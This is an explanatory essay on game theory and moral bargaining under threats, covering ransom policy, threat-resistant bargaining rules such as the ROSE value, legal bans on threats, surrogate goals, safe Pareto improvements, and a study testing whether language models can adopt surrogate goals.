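Some kidnappers also want things they can get even when their demands are refused. Todd Sandler, who co-wrote the 2016 study, has said that terrorists continued to kidnap Americans and Britons for publicity. Americans were the most frequent victims, with 84 kidnapped since 2001, though he believes there would have been far more if their government had paid. Armed groups in Colombia kidnapped nearly 40,000 people over forty years, and research by Danielle Gilbert, summarised by Wyer, describes kidnapping there as a way to enforce taxes. A group can gain from punishing one person for not paying, even if it never collects a ransom, because others will then pay their taxes. According to *Beyond Ransom and Political Concessions*, much remains unknown about why violent political groups start kidnapping.

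Refusal has also led to the deaths of hostages. In March 1973, the Palestinian group Black September seized diplomats in Sudan. HSToday reports that the captors killed two Americans and a Belgian shortly after broadcasts of the American president's remarks. The killings helped establish the policy of making no concessions. The reputation this created may have benefited later targets, but not the three hostages who were killed.

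### When a carried-out threat would be a catastrophe

The case for refusal weakens as threats become more harmful. Suppose Bob counts Alice's cruelty as 99 units of harm instead of 9. If she carries out the threat, he ends with −94, 100 units worse than the fair deal. Giving in to her demand of 10 still loses him only 4 units. Refusal is then the better policy only if it prevents more than 96% of threats. None of the ransom estimates is close to that, though threateners who are better at prediction than kidnappers might respond to his policy more reliably.

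Partial refusal doesn't solve this problem. Alice's payoffs haven't changed, so Bob still has to refuse more than two-thirds of the time to make her demand of 10 unprofitable. If she makes the demand anyway, his average payoff is about −62.

Unlike refusing, giving in also limits how much Bob can lose. Even if threateners took everything, he would lose only the 6 units he would have had under the fair deal. By his own values, that is better than taking more than a 6% risk that someone carries out a threat that does 99 units of harm. A person who thinks suffering matters far more than anything else could therefore decide to give in every time and accept losing all their resources to people with worse values.

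But the loss from giving in may be larger than it looks. If Bob would otherwise have used his units to prevent suffering, each one he hands over leaves some animals unprotected. The figure of 99 compares Alice's cruelty with the good he could do with one unit, so it will be lower if he can prevent as much suffering per unit as she can cause. Giving in may also lead to threats against other people who share his values. Bob could count those threats as part of the harm of giving in, but each of the others has the same reason to give in when threatened.

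Bob would make matters worse if he compromised by refusing mild threats and giving in to terrible ones. Threateners would learn to threaten the worst harm they could do, and they would carry out some of those threats through misjudgement or to protect their reputations. To avoid this, Bob would have to refuse even the threats he fears most, where a mistake by either side would be hardest to accept.

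## Bargaining rules and laws that exclude threats

If Bob refuses on his own to give in to threats, he can still meet someone like Alice, who has committed herself to ignoring his policy. The two could instead agree to divide the gains by a rule that disregards how much each could hurt the other. Philosophers have debated such rules since the 1950s, when a philosopher tried to settle a quarrel between two musicians.

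### The pianist and the trumpeter

*Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* (Braithwaite 1955) uses game theory to arbitrate between two neighbours who disturb each other. Luke plays classical piano, Matthew plays jazz trumpet, and they have to decide who plays on which evenings. The table shows what an evening is worth to each, with Luke's payoff first. The payoffs are those in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021), multiplied by 18 to remove fractions.

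| | Matthew is silent | Matthew plays |
|---|---|---|
| **Luke is silent** | 3 and 0 | 9 and 18 |
| **Luke plays** | 18 and 4 | 0 and 2 |

Each man likes best to play alone. Between silence and both playing at once, Luke prefers silence and Matthew prefers both playing.

*Review of Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* (Suppes, 1958) explains how Braithwaite got from these preferences to a division of evenings. Braithwaite first needed a common unit for the two men's payoffs. He assumed that the two would gain equally if each in turn switched from his safest strategy to the one that most limits what the other can secure, while the other kept to his own safest strategy. With these payoffs, one of Matthew's units counts as much as 1.2 of Luke's.

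Braithwaite then treated the men as opponents in a zero-sum game, in which each tries to do as well as he can relative to the other. Both do best by playing every evening, which leaves Luke 2.4 units behind. Finally, he had the men cooperate to do as well as they can while keeping that gap. They take turns, with Luke playing on 17 evenings out of every 43 and Matthew on the other 26.

Matthew gets more evenings because both would play at once if they reached no agreement. If both would stay silent instead, Luke would start 3 units ahead, and the same method would give him 26 evenings and Matthew 17. Matthew's plan to play over Luke is also a threat by Schelling's definition, since Matthew would rather stop if Luke kept playing anyway.

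Braithwaite defends his common unit of utility mainly with geometry, and Suppes doubts that the musicians would accept it. But Matthew has the advantage even without a common unit. Nash's rule does not use one, and it gives Luke only one evening in 14 if the disagreement point is both musicians playing at once.

### Rawls's objection and Gauthier's starting point

The political philosopher John Rawls criticised Braithwaite's solution in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagined replacing the trumpeter with a drummer who does not care whether his neighbour, a violinist, plays. By Braithwaite's reasoning, it would be fair for the drummer to play as often as he liked. Rawls concluded that a fair division has to start from a situation that is itself morally acceptable. *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka, 2025) quotes a later passage in which Rawls rejected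 the maxim "To persons according to their threat advantage" as a basis for political justice. Rawls thought that a fair agreement must also remove bargaining advantages that come from history and accident.

David Gauthier tried to exclude threats while basing morality on what rational people would agree to. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he required bargaining to start from what each person would have if no one had gained by making others worse off. Alice and Bob would then start from 5 units each and settle at 6 each, however cruel Alice could be.

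Gauthier's requirement needs some adjustment for moral disputes. Alice's cruelty takes nothing Bob owns, so it worsens his position only if setbacks to his moral aims count. If they do, Paul's ordinary meat eating also worsens Victoria's position, and he could not use it as his starting point in bargaining. To avoid this, the parties would have to limit the exclusion to harm that someone does, or plans to do, to win concessions.

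Gauthier argued that a bargain based on coercion would not last. In one of his stories, masters and slaves agree to end slavery on terms that leave the former slaves serving their old masters. Once the masters have put away their whips, the former slaves see no reason to go on serving. But this argument works only if the stronger side gives up its means of coercion. Alice can be cruel next year as easily as this year, so Bob will still have a reason to pay her.

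Alice can also object that she has no self-interested reason to accept Gauthier's starting point. She would get 10 units by threatening Bob under Nash's rule, but only 6 by starting from 5–5. Gauthier's own account of rationality doesn't clearly help. He recommended being a *constrained maximiser*, who does her part in a fair arrangement if she expects others to do theirs and if she gains compared with everyone acting without restraint. Alice would instead lose 4 units. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports that critics doubt whether people can bind themselves to such a disposition or recognise it in others.

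### The ROSE value

Mathematical rules can also limit how much a party gains by making threats. Under the coco value, parties gain by making their weapons more terrible, a problem *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* discusses. In 2022 a researcher who writes as Diffractor proposed the *ROSE value* (random-order surplus extraction) to weaken this incentive.

The rule imagines that a coin toss decides which party moves first. Suppose it is Alice. She commits to an action, and assumes that Bob will respond with whatever is best for him. She then offers him just enough to make him choose the response with the highest total payoff, and keeps the rest. The most she can get in this way is her extractable surplus, *E*_A. Bob accepts that she will get this much, but proposes that they move to the best outcome available to them jointly, and he keeps everything above *E*_A. If Bob moves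 first, the roles are the other way round. If *S* is the highest total they can reach, the average over both orders gives Alice

(*S* + *E*_A − *E*_B)/2

and gives Bob (*S* − *E*_A + *E*_B)/2. The formula has the same shape as Nash's, but with what each can extract in place of what their threats would leave them with.

For example, suppose Bob can choose between two joint plans. One gives Alice 8 units and him 4, and the other gives her 4 and him 8. Without threats he picks the second, and both rules give 4 to Alice and 8 to Bob. Suppose Alice can also spend 1 unit on cruelty that does 9 units of harm to Bob. If she moves first and commits to cruelty whatever he does, the highest total the two can reach falls from 12 to 2. Bob could get −1 by himself, so she can extract only 3. That is less than the 4 she gets without the threat, and the ROSE value stays at 4 and 8.

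She does gain if she can be cruel only when Bob picks his favourite plan. When she moves first, Bob then does best to choose her plan, so she gets 8. When he moves first, he chooses his own plan, and she then has no reason to be cruel, so she gets 4. Under the ROSE value, her average rises to 6 and his falls to 6. Under Nash's rule, the same power would give her 8. If her cruelty did 13 units of harm instead of 9, she would get 10 under Nash's rule but still 6 under the ROSE value.

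For this reason, Diffractor calls the solution threat-resistant, not threat-proof. The formal result covers only means of destruction that a party can use without loss to itself and that do the same damage whatever the target does. Giving every party such means, however powerful, leaves all the ROSE values unchanged. In most of the earlier examples, Alice's threat depends on Bob's answer, so the result does not cover it. Diffractor leaves open whether any rule can handle conditional threats better.

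Diffractor also proves several other properties. When the parties can pay each other, the ROSE values add up to the highest possible total, and every party gets at least as much as it could guarantee itself. Small changes in payoffs change the values only slightly, and identical parties receive equal amounts. The solution is also unique in a simple case where Bob can act but Alice can only pay him. In that solution, Alice pays just enough to leave Bob as well off as he could make himself without her payment.

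The uniqueness proof starts with a version of the game where this result is the only reasonable one. It then adds actions that let Bob freely destroy payoffs, which by assumption doesn't change the result. Restoring Bob's other original actions doesn't change it either, because he could already produce their outcomes by destroying payoffs. Removing the added actions can't help Bob, since it leaves him fewer options, but he can still guarantee himself his best payoff. He must therefore get exactly that, and Alice gets the rest. Diffractor has no comparably satisfying argument for games where both players can act.

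An early version of the rule, based on Shapley's method, had problems with larger groups. In one test case, a shared house contained a bomb, modelled as a player that gets 0 if it explodes and −1 if it doesn't. The rule gave the bomb too little to make up for not exploding, and everyone lost. The final version avoids this by putting all the players in a random order instead of dividing them into two teams.

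Diffractor has not proved that a solution always exists when the parties have no freely transferable resource, and some of these bargaining problems have more than one. If there are several, the parties have to bargain over which to use. They can still rule out some agreements, because every ROSE solution is at least as good for both parties as tossing a coin to decide who gets their way, with the loser free to walk away.

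One objection is that the rule can be too harsh on people who have already done something useful. If a baker has made a loaf that he can only sell to Alice or throw away, under the rule she owes him only one cent for it. He could protect himself by agreeing on a price before baking, but people who did good before anyone thought of trading could not have done this.

The ROSE value also doesn't answer Alice's objection to Gauthier. Diffractor has not derived it from simpler assumptions about how agents behave, so it is better understood as a norm that parties might adopt than as a prediction of what they will do. Even if everyone followed it, Alice could still gain from a conditional threat, though making the harm worse than it takes for Bob to prefer her plan would gain her nothing more.

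### When the bargainers are moral theories

A person who is unsure which moral theory is correct faces a similar choice of starting point. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) treats the person's decision as a bargain between parts of that person, each committed to a different theory. The paper applies a version of Nash's rule, which requires a disagreement point. One candidate is the *random dictator* point, where a single theory, picked at random, determines the decision.

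Suppose someone is equally confident in a theory that values only help for the poor and one that values only help for animals. If they followed just one theory, the outcome would be worth 10 on that theory and 0 on the other, so the random dictator point is 5 and 5. If a compromise could produce a total of 12 that can be divided freely between the theories, each gets 6.

Suppose instead that the disagreement point is the worst the person could do by each theory's standard. The worst option is worth 0 on the poverty theory, but −4 on the animal theory because the person could be cruel to animals. Nash's rule then gives the poverty theory 8 and the animal theory 4. The animal theory loses 2 units just because it condemns an option that neither theory recommends.

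The random dictator point excludes that option, because neither theory would choose it if it were in charge. It doesn't exclude harmful side effects. If the best way to help the poor involved cheap meat, and was worth −4 on the animal theory, the disagreement point would be 5 for the poverty theory and 3 for the animal theory, and the bargain would give them 7 and 5. This would involve no threat, since the poverty theory recommends that policy anyway.

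In *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant (2022) discusses a different starting point, where each theory gets a share of the person's resources proportional to the person's confidence in it. This resembles giving Alice and Bob 5 units each, and it leaves the same question open, because one theory could threaten to spend its share on something the other abhors.

A person can settle that question by deciding that the theories in their head may not threaten one another, but Alice and Bob have nobody above them to decide this. Even within one person, the result under Nash's rule can depend on whether the theories bargain over all of the person's decisions together or one at a time. In the published version of *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt leave open whether the bargaining approach is better than maximising expected moral value across theories.

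### Laws against threats

Between people, a legal system can act as the higher authority. Most countries already outlaw some kinds of extortion. In England, the Theft Act 1968 makes it blackmail to back an unwarranted demand with menaces. A demand is unwarranted unless the person making it believes that she has reasonable grounds for it and that menaces are a proper way to press it. This test depends on the threatener's own beliefs, which is awkward when the parties dispute those beliefs. The offence also covers only gains and losses of money or property, so it would not apply if Alice demanded that Bob end his campaign against cruelty.

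A legislature could outlaw the threatened act instead of the demand. If all cruelty to animals is illegal, a court would not have to determine why Alice was cruel. Courts could also refuse to enforce any contract that binds her to cruelty, which would help if she has no other way to commit herself. But a ban on acts also restricts people who would do them for other reasons. Forethought warns that under majority rule, a majority could outlaw things it cares little about but a minority values highly. If the law treated everything that offends someone as a possible threat, it could prohibit the differences that make moral trade possible.

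In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill say it isn't obvious to them that a legal system that reliably prevented the most destructive threats would be stable and acceptable to all sides. They don't develop the point, but the example of Alice and Bob can be used to test it.

### Who gains from a ban

Suppose that talks fail 10% of the time, with or without threats, and that each party then carries out any threat it has made. The table shows what Alice and Bob get on average.

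| | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both can threaten | 4.9 | 4.9 | 9.8 |
| Only Alice can threaten | 9.4 | 1.4 | 10.8 |
| A ban on threats | 5.9 | 5.9 | 11.8 |
| A ban, for which Bob pays Alice 4 units | 9.9 | 1.9 | 11.8 |

If both Alice and Bob can make threats, each gains 1 unit from a ban, so both have reason to accept one. If only Alice can, she would lose 3.5 units from a ban. Bob could get her to accept it by giving her between 3.5 and 4.5 units, and no animals would suffer when talks failed. But Alice would still get most of what she could have extorted. A ban that everyone accepts voluntarily can therefore stop threats from being carried out and still leave people like Bob open to extortion.

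When there are many parties, those who can do the most harm may hold out for the largest payments. Parties without such power could reach an agreement among themselves, but the parties that stayed out could still threaten them.

### Agreements made before anyone has the advantage

Alice has a better reason to accept a ban if she doesn't yet know whether she will have the power to threaten. Rawls used a similar idea in his *original position*, a thought experiment in which people choose the rules of their society without knowing their own place in it. Binmore (2007) argues that all the fairness norms people actually use share this structure. But the original position is only a thought experiment, and Alice can decline to take part if she already knows her position. If she were really uncertain about it, she would have a selfish reason to agree to the ban.

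Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) explores deals of this kind between great powers. In its main example, the United States and China each have 10 units of resources and an even chance of winning a decisive advantage from advanced AI. The winner would get 10,000 units, and the loser would be left with 1. They could instead agree to take 5,000 each. If each country values every tenfold increase in its resources equally, the gamble is worth only as much to it as a guaranteed 100 units. Both would accept an even split as long as neither had more than about a 92% chance of winning.

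A ban on threats could work similarly. If Alice and Bob are equally likely to be the only one who can threaten, each expects 5.4 units without a ban, the average of 9.4 and 1.4. With a ban, each expects 5.9, so both would agree to it without any payment.

However, Alice and Bob value resources linearly, which makes them harder to satisfy than the two powers. The gamble in Forethought's example is worth slightly more than 5,000 units to such a party, and an even split offers no gain. A ban on threats still helps because it prevents waste, but both accept it only if each has between a 44% and a 56% chance of getting the advantage. Outside that narrow range, the party more likely to make threats would want compensation for accepting the ban.

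Forethought argues that parties should expect to gain more from such deals the earlier they make them, because their uncertainty will shrink over time. But an early deal would bind them before they have had time to reflect. An early ban on threats could fix the list of forbidden harms before anyone knows which harms matter most.

### Detecting and punishing breaches

Even if both sides welcomed a ban on threats, each would be tempted to break it. If Bob obeys the ban, Alice can expect 9.4 units by threatening him and 5.9 by obeying, so she gains 3.5 by breaking it. If the authorities catch her half of the time, the penalty has to exceed 7 units to deter her, which is more than the 5.9 she would have if she obeyed.

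The chance of catching Alice could be low, because Bob may want to hide having paid her so that others don't learn that he pays. Alice can also avoid making an open demand by becoming cruel first and letting Bob make her an offer, like the newcomer who takes up meat in the hope of a payment. A court would then face Ord's problem of counterfactual trust.

One possible penalty is to stop dealing with anyone who makes threats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar strategy for people who meet repeatedly, in which they keep their agreements with innocent partners but not with anyone who has wronged an innocent partner. This penalty isn't a threat by the never-met baseline, because it leaves the offender where she would have been without the others. But it may be too weak. A fair deal brings Alice only 0.9 units more on average than isolation, so exclusion would have to deprive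 her of about four later deals to outweigh a gain of 3.5, or about eight if she is caught half the time. She could also keep threatening the people who exclude her.

Such a strategy also depends on people's ability to tell the innocent from the guilty, which gets harder as the group grows. Some members have to take on the burden of punishing offenders for everyone's benefit. Research on the evolution of cooperation suggests that people willing to punish can sustain almost any norm, so they could also maintain a custom of paying Alice and punishing those who refuse.

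Stronger penalties, such as fines or imprisonment, leave the offender worse off than if she had never met the others, so announcing them is a threat in the same sense as Alice's. A society can make an exception for penalties that respond only to threats, but everyone then has to agree on who threatened first. In a game of Chicken where both drivers have committed to going straight, each can call the other's commitment a threat and say that she never gives in to threats.

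The parties can avoid some of this by consenting to the penalty in advance. Alice and Bob could each deposit some units with a third party, and whoever makes a threat would forfeit their deposit. Neither would then be imposing the penalty on the other. But the deposit must be large enough to deter threats, and Forethought notes that escrow cannot hold wealth that people don't have yet.

Great powers have no court above them, so they may have to rely on each other to enforce a ban on threats. Forethought suggests that they could grow in step, watching each other and retaliating against small violations before either gains a decisive lead. This requires that each can see what the other is doing, cares enough about the future, and can't win with a single violation. Arms control partly worked this way. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences so that the United States and the Soviet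 Union would stay vulnerable to each other. A ban on threats that relied on mutual vulnerability would leave both sides with the means to carry out threats, which they could use if deterrence failed.

Another suggestion is to build AI systems that enforce an agreement even against the party that built them. These systems would have to work the first time, since the parties would rely on them before anyone had much experience with them. The parties would also have to agree on what counts as a threat. Victoria's definition might include Paul's request for something in return for giving up meat, while Alice's might leave out anything done to animals.

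## Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements

Laws and bargaining rules are meant to stop Alice from making threats or gaining from them. Another approach lets her keep making threats but changes what she threatens to do. If Bob can get her to threaten something harmless instead of cruelty, no animal suffers when a threat fails.

### A harmless target for threats

Baumann proposed surrogate goals in his 2017 paper *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. A *surrogate goal* is a goal that a party adds to its existing ones, meant to draw threats away from what it values. Thwarting the added goal does the party no harm. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's reading list *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, the researcher Caspar Oesterheld had suggested the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Yudkowsky arrived at a similar one independently.

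In Baumann's example, someone who fears being killed also comes to care strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. An extortionist can then threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening murder. If the target refuses to pay and the extortionist carries out the threat, the sphere is made but nobody is killed.

Few people could make themselves care about a platinum sphere, but they might be able to give such a goal to an AI system that acts for them. Suppose Bob has an agent bargain for him and instructs it to act as if Alice did 9 units of harm whenever she burned 1 unit of her own resources. Burning a unit wastes it but hurts no animal. The table uses the payoffs from the earlier threat.

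| What happens | Alice | Bob, as his agent counts it | Bob in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| They make the fair deal | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| The agent gives in | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| The agent refuses, and Alice is cruel | 4 | −4 | −4 |
| The agent refuses, and Alice burns a unit | 4 | −4 | 5 |

Alice's leverage over the agent is 9 with either threat, so she can expect the same response to both. If the agent gives in a third of the time, she averages 6 either way, while Bob averages −2 if she threatens the animals and 4 if she threatens to burn a unit.

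Unlike a policy of refusing, a surrogate goal takes nothing from Alice, so she has no reason to resist it. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) mention in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* that Bob also doesn't need to know whether she would have made a threat or how the bargaining would have gone. If he instead offered her a fixed sum to leave him alone, he would have to work out how she would otherwise have treated him.

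### Getting the threatener to switch

Alice will threaten the surrogate goal only if she believes that Bob's agent cares about it. If she thinks the goal is fake, she will threaten the animals instead, and the agent will respond as it would have without the surrogate, so Bob loses nothing. Bob should announce the goal before the agent adopts it, because an agent that already hates burnt money will not want people to know that they can threaten it by burning money. Alice might be able to check an AI system's goals by running a copy of it, which she could not do with a person.

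The surrogate should also be about as costly to threaten as the original goal. Suppose cruelty would bring Alice a fine of 0.5 units on top of the unit she spends on it. Her threat against the animals would be worth making only if it had at least a 38% chance of success, while a threat to burn a unit would need only 33%. The surrogate would therefore encourage her to make more threats, unless Bob's agent cared only if she burned at least 1.5 units. If the surrogate is too costly to threaten, threateners would be worse off and might harm the animals to punish Bob for adopting it.

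If both threats cost the same and work equally well, Alice might still threaten the animals. Bob could make burning slightly cheaper for her than cruelty, but this would make threats a little more attractive. Or he could have his agent give in slightly less often to threats against the animals. Oesterheld and colleagues note that with the second method, if Alice overlooks the surrogate, the agent will refuse her more often than Bob would have wanted.

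These details are harder to get right if Bob doesn't know how much Alice would lose by being cruel. Baumann treats such private information as a key obstacle in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* and models it mathematically in *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019). Suppose that half of all threateners would lose 1 unit by being cruel, and that the other half would lose 2 because their customers would leave. If threatening the surrogate means losing 1 unit, both groups have reason to accept it, but the second group then loses less than before. If it means losing 2 units, the first group will go on threatening animals. No single amount keeps threats as attractive as before to everyone and also draws all of the threats away from the animals.

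Bob may also have to coordinate with people who share his concern. In the earlier three-party example, Alice could threaten both Bob and Carol with a single act of cruelty to animals. If Bob's agent hates burnt money and Carol's hates platinum spheres, Alice has to spend twice as much to threaten them both through their surrogates, so she will prefer to threaten the animals. Bob and Carol can avoid this by sharing a surrogate, but each might gain by quietly choosing a different one and leaving the other to receive the threats.

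Finally, the surrogate should not affect what the agent does when no one is threatening it. Bob doesn't want the agent to spend his resources preventing strangers from burning money. Baumann suggests choosing something that almost never comes up, like the sphere, or having the agent care about the surrogate only when someone thwarts it to carry out a threat. The second option requires the agent to tell threats from ordinary trade, which is already difficult when people ask for money to give up meat.

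Baumann also considers a surrogate goal that its holder would be glad to see thwarted. Bob's agent could treat a gift of 1 unit to an animal sanctuary as 9 units of harm. If Alice carried out her threat, she would be giving money to the sanctuary. Baumann calls this version particularly brittle, since the agent must not try to stop anyone else from giving to sanctuaries.

### Improving a game without predicting it

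Surrogate goals are a special case of a more general method, safe Pareto improvements. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a hypothetical case in which two countries both want a sparsely populated desert where geologists have found oil. Each appoints a representative, who can send troops to claim the desert or use them only to defend existing territory. The table lists the first country's payoff first.

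| | Second claims the desert | Second holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **First claims the desert** | −3 and −3 (war) | 2 and 0 |
| **First holds back** | 0 and 2 | 1 and 1 |

The countries could also act without troops, but an armed country would invade an unarmed one, so a representative always does better with troops. If neither had troops, the payoffs would be the same as in the table, except that rival claims would give each country 1 instead of leading to war.

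The two governments do not know what their representatives will choose, and each may expect to get the desert, so they may be unable to agree on a division. They can still agree to tell both representatives to leave the troops at home and to treat two rival claims as if they were as bad as war. The representatives then face the same choice as before, with the same payoffs. If they would have gone to war, the countries now get 1 each instead of −3. Otherwise, nothing changes. For example, if each would have claimed the desert a quarter of the time, each country's average rises from 0.75 to 1.

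Each government has to make its instruction conditional on the other giving the same one, since otherwise either could send troops against an unarmed neighbour.

To state this generally, let Π(*G*) be the outcome that the representatives reach when they play a game *G*, and let *u* be the payoffs of the parties they represent. A game *G*′ is a *safe Pareto improvement* on *G* if

*u*(Π(*G*′)) ≥ *u*(Π(*G*))

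for every party with certainty. The payoffs are those the parties really care about, whatever they have told their representatives to care about.

Proving that a change is safe requires assumptions about how representatives play, and Oesterheld and Conitzer make two. First, representatives never choose a *strictly dominated* action, one that does worse than some other action whatever the other side does, so removing it changes nothing. Second, they play *isomorphic* games in the same way. Two games are isomorphic if the first can be turned into the second by renaming the actions, multiplying each player's payoffs by a positive number and adding a constant. The game without troops is isomorphic to the armed one because only the names of the actions differ.

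In some games, one party can make a safe improvement alone. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe two robots that share a resource. The second robot guards it closely because the first would otherwise steal as much as it could, and the guarding slows both down. The first robot's owner can forbid it to steal and tell it to choose between projects as if it were still stealing and the second robot were still guarding. The second robot then no longer needs to guard the resource, and both owners gain.

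Bob's surrogate goal also changes only one party's instructions, but these two assumptions don't quite prove that it is safe. If Alice would lose as much by burning a unit as by being cruel, neither option is strictly dominated, so she might still choose cruelty. Bob would have a firmer guarantee if she also agreed to threaten only the surrogate.

Finding a safe improvement can be difficult even when the two assumptions hold. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, so no known method works quickly for every large game. The task is much easier if the parties can create new actions that lead to any payoffs the original game allows. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) applies similar reasoning to someone who chooses which game others will play but cannot predict the result.

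### A safer game of Chicken

Safe Pareto improvements don't require representatives with altered goals. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use *token games*, in which the parties' moves only determine which of their promised actions they take afterwards. For example, each player might write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper. They reveal the papers together, then do what they had agreed to do for that pair of answers.

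Their example is a version of Chicken in which the second driver can also concede, which gives the first driver 8 and the second 0. The second driver always does better by swerving than by conceding, so we can assume neither expects a concession. But conceding produces the highest total payoff, so it is useful if the drivers can pay each other.

| Choices | Original payoffs | Token game payoffs | How the drivers produce them |
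|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9 and −9 | −2 and −2 | They crash 5 times in 12 and both swerve otherwise |
| Only the first dares | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 | The second concedes and the first pays 3 |
| Only the second dares | 1 and 5 | 3 and 5 | The second concedes and the first pays 5 |
| Both swerve | 3 and 3 | 4 and 4 | The second concedes and the first pays 4 |

Each payoff *v* becomes 0.5*v* + 2.5. Because the same formula applies to every payoff, the drivers have the same reasons to dare or swerve as before. No payoff falls, since none was above 5. Both drivers can therefore accept the token game even if each is sure that the other would have swerved.

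By agreeing to crash 5 times in 12, the drivers keep some of the danger and can guarantee that neither ends up worse off than without the agreement. If they always replaced the crash with something harmless, daring would be less risky and they might both do it. A driver who had expected to win 5 because the other was afraid of crashing could then end up with less.

### Burning, paying and selling the losses

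Sauerberg and Oesterheld work out when such improvements exist if the players can also destroy some of their own payoff. Surprisingly, this ability can help. Suppose an outcome gives two players 4 and 0, and a safe improvement has to raise the first player's payoff to 5 and leave the second's at 0. If the only way to give the first player 5 also gives the second 5, the second can promise to destroy those 5 units, so that the payoffs keep the pattern of the original game.

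For two players with this ability, a safe improvement that preserves the game's structure exists if every outcome left after removing dominated actions is inefficient, meaning a Pareto improvement on it is available. One can also exist if exactly one remaining pair of payoffs is efficient, but that pair must give at least one player their highest payoff in the remaining game, and the same player must get less in some other outcome. If the players could not have found a safe improvement without burning, however, burning can help only one of them.

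Payments between the players make safe improvements possible more often. With payments, a safe improvement always exists if none of the remaining outcomes has the highest possible total payoff. If some do, a safe improvement requires that one player get the same payoff in all the outcomes with that total. That payoff must be the player's best or worst in the remaining game, and the player must have at least one other possible payoff.

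One of Sauerberg and Oesterheld's examples is a game of Chicken without the option to concede, where the first driver gets 6 for daring alone and the second gets 5. The total payoff is highest, at 7, when the first driver dares and the second swerves. With payments, the first driver's payoffs can change from *v* to 0.8*v* + 1.2, while the second's stay the same. A crash then gives them −6 and −9 instead of −9 each. The second driver loses nothing from this change but has no reason to favor it.

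If both drivers get 5 for daring alone, every outcome except a crash has a total of 6, and payments between them cannot produce a safe improvement. They can instead involve an outsider by promising that if both papers say "dare", they will both swerve and then pay 24 units in total to whoever holds a certain contract. Each driver still ends with −9, so they have as much reason as before to avoid both daring, but the contract holder receives the 24 units that a crash would have destroyed. The drivers sell the contract in advance and split the price. If a buyer thinks that each will dare one time in six, independently of the other, the contract is worth 24/36, or about 0.67, and each driver gains about 0.33 whatever happens.

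With a willing buyer, this works for almost any game in which the total depends on what the players do. It requires that the buyer can't influence the players, that the players learn nothing from the price, and that they don't raise the contract's price by committing beforehand to make a bad outcome more likely. For moral threats, the first requirement is the most worrying, because anyone holding a contract that pays out when Alice and Bob fail to agree would want them to fail.

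Sauerberg and Oesterheld also generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 to 9 actions per player. Token games with payments produced safe improvements much more often than earlier methods, and the improvements were larger. However, random payoffs are weak evidence of how often real threats have the right structure, and all these methods need enforceable promises. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) look for improvements that rely on promises whose breach others can detect by observing the game, such as a promise not to use certain actions. Alice and Bob could check such promises without inspecting each other's goals.

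### Programs that renegotiate

In the theory so far, the parties accept an improvement because they can't or won't predict how the original game would go. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) ask whether parties with definite but possibly mistaken expectations would also accept one. In a *program game*, each party submits a computer program that reads the other's program and then acts. This is one way for each party to make its commitments conditional on the other's.

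In their example, two people leave it to AI assistants to arrange a meeting. Slot 1 gives the first person a payoff of 3 and the second a payoff of 1, and slot 2 gives the reverse. Slot 3 gives each of them 1, and if the assistants disagree, there is no meeting and both people get 0. This may happen if each person expects the other's assistant to give way, because both assistants may then insist on their owner's favourite slot.

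To prevent this, the programs can *renegotiate*. Each first works out what would happen if both followed their original instructions. If the result would be wasteful and both programs accept the same improvement on it, they make that improvement. Otherwise they follow the original instructions. A person can still insist on slot 1, but their program will agree to slot 3 if both would otherwise get nothing.

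DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each party expects to do at least as well by using some renegotiating program as by using one that never renegotiates. Their main assumption is that the parties are certain nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate. This assumption is plausible in the meeting example, because a program that renegotiates is still just as demanding towards one that does not.

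The parties still have to accept the same improvement. To make this more likely, DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program name a set of acceptable outcomes that depends on the other program. Under similar assumptions, each party is willing to renegotiate at least until both get the lowest payoff they could receive in any efficient outcome. In the meeting example, that payoff is 1 for each party. Neither party risks a worse deal by accepting that much, because the added outcomes give the other side no reason to hold out for more. The proof doesn't guarantee anything better, and in some cases the parties get only this minimum.

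Bob's minimum is low because, if he and Alice can divide their 12 units in any way, the worst efficient outcome for him gives her everything and leaves him with 0. Renegotiation would then raise him from −4 to at least 0 when a threat fails, and the animals would be safe. But he might still get much less than the 5 he would have had if he had never met her.

These results also assume that the programs can read each other perfectly. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* warns that such transparency could make aggressive commitments more believable and therefore more tempting.

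### A test with language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can treat a surrogate threat like an ordinary one. They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory, or it will pay to spread damaging rumours about his business. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. A third version of each scenario contained a pointless threat, such as spending money on pineapple pizzas.

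They compared four methods. The first was to explain surrogate goals in a prompt and tell the model to adopt one. The second was to fine-tune the model, or train it further on examples, to respond to surrogate threats as it had responded to ordinary ones. The third split the task into three separate prompts. The model first judged whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat, then rewrote it as an ordinary threat, and finally responded to the rewritten version. The fourth was the same, except that they fine-tuned a model to do the rewriting.

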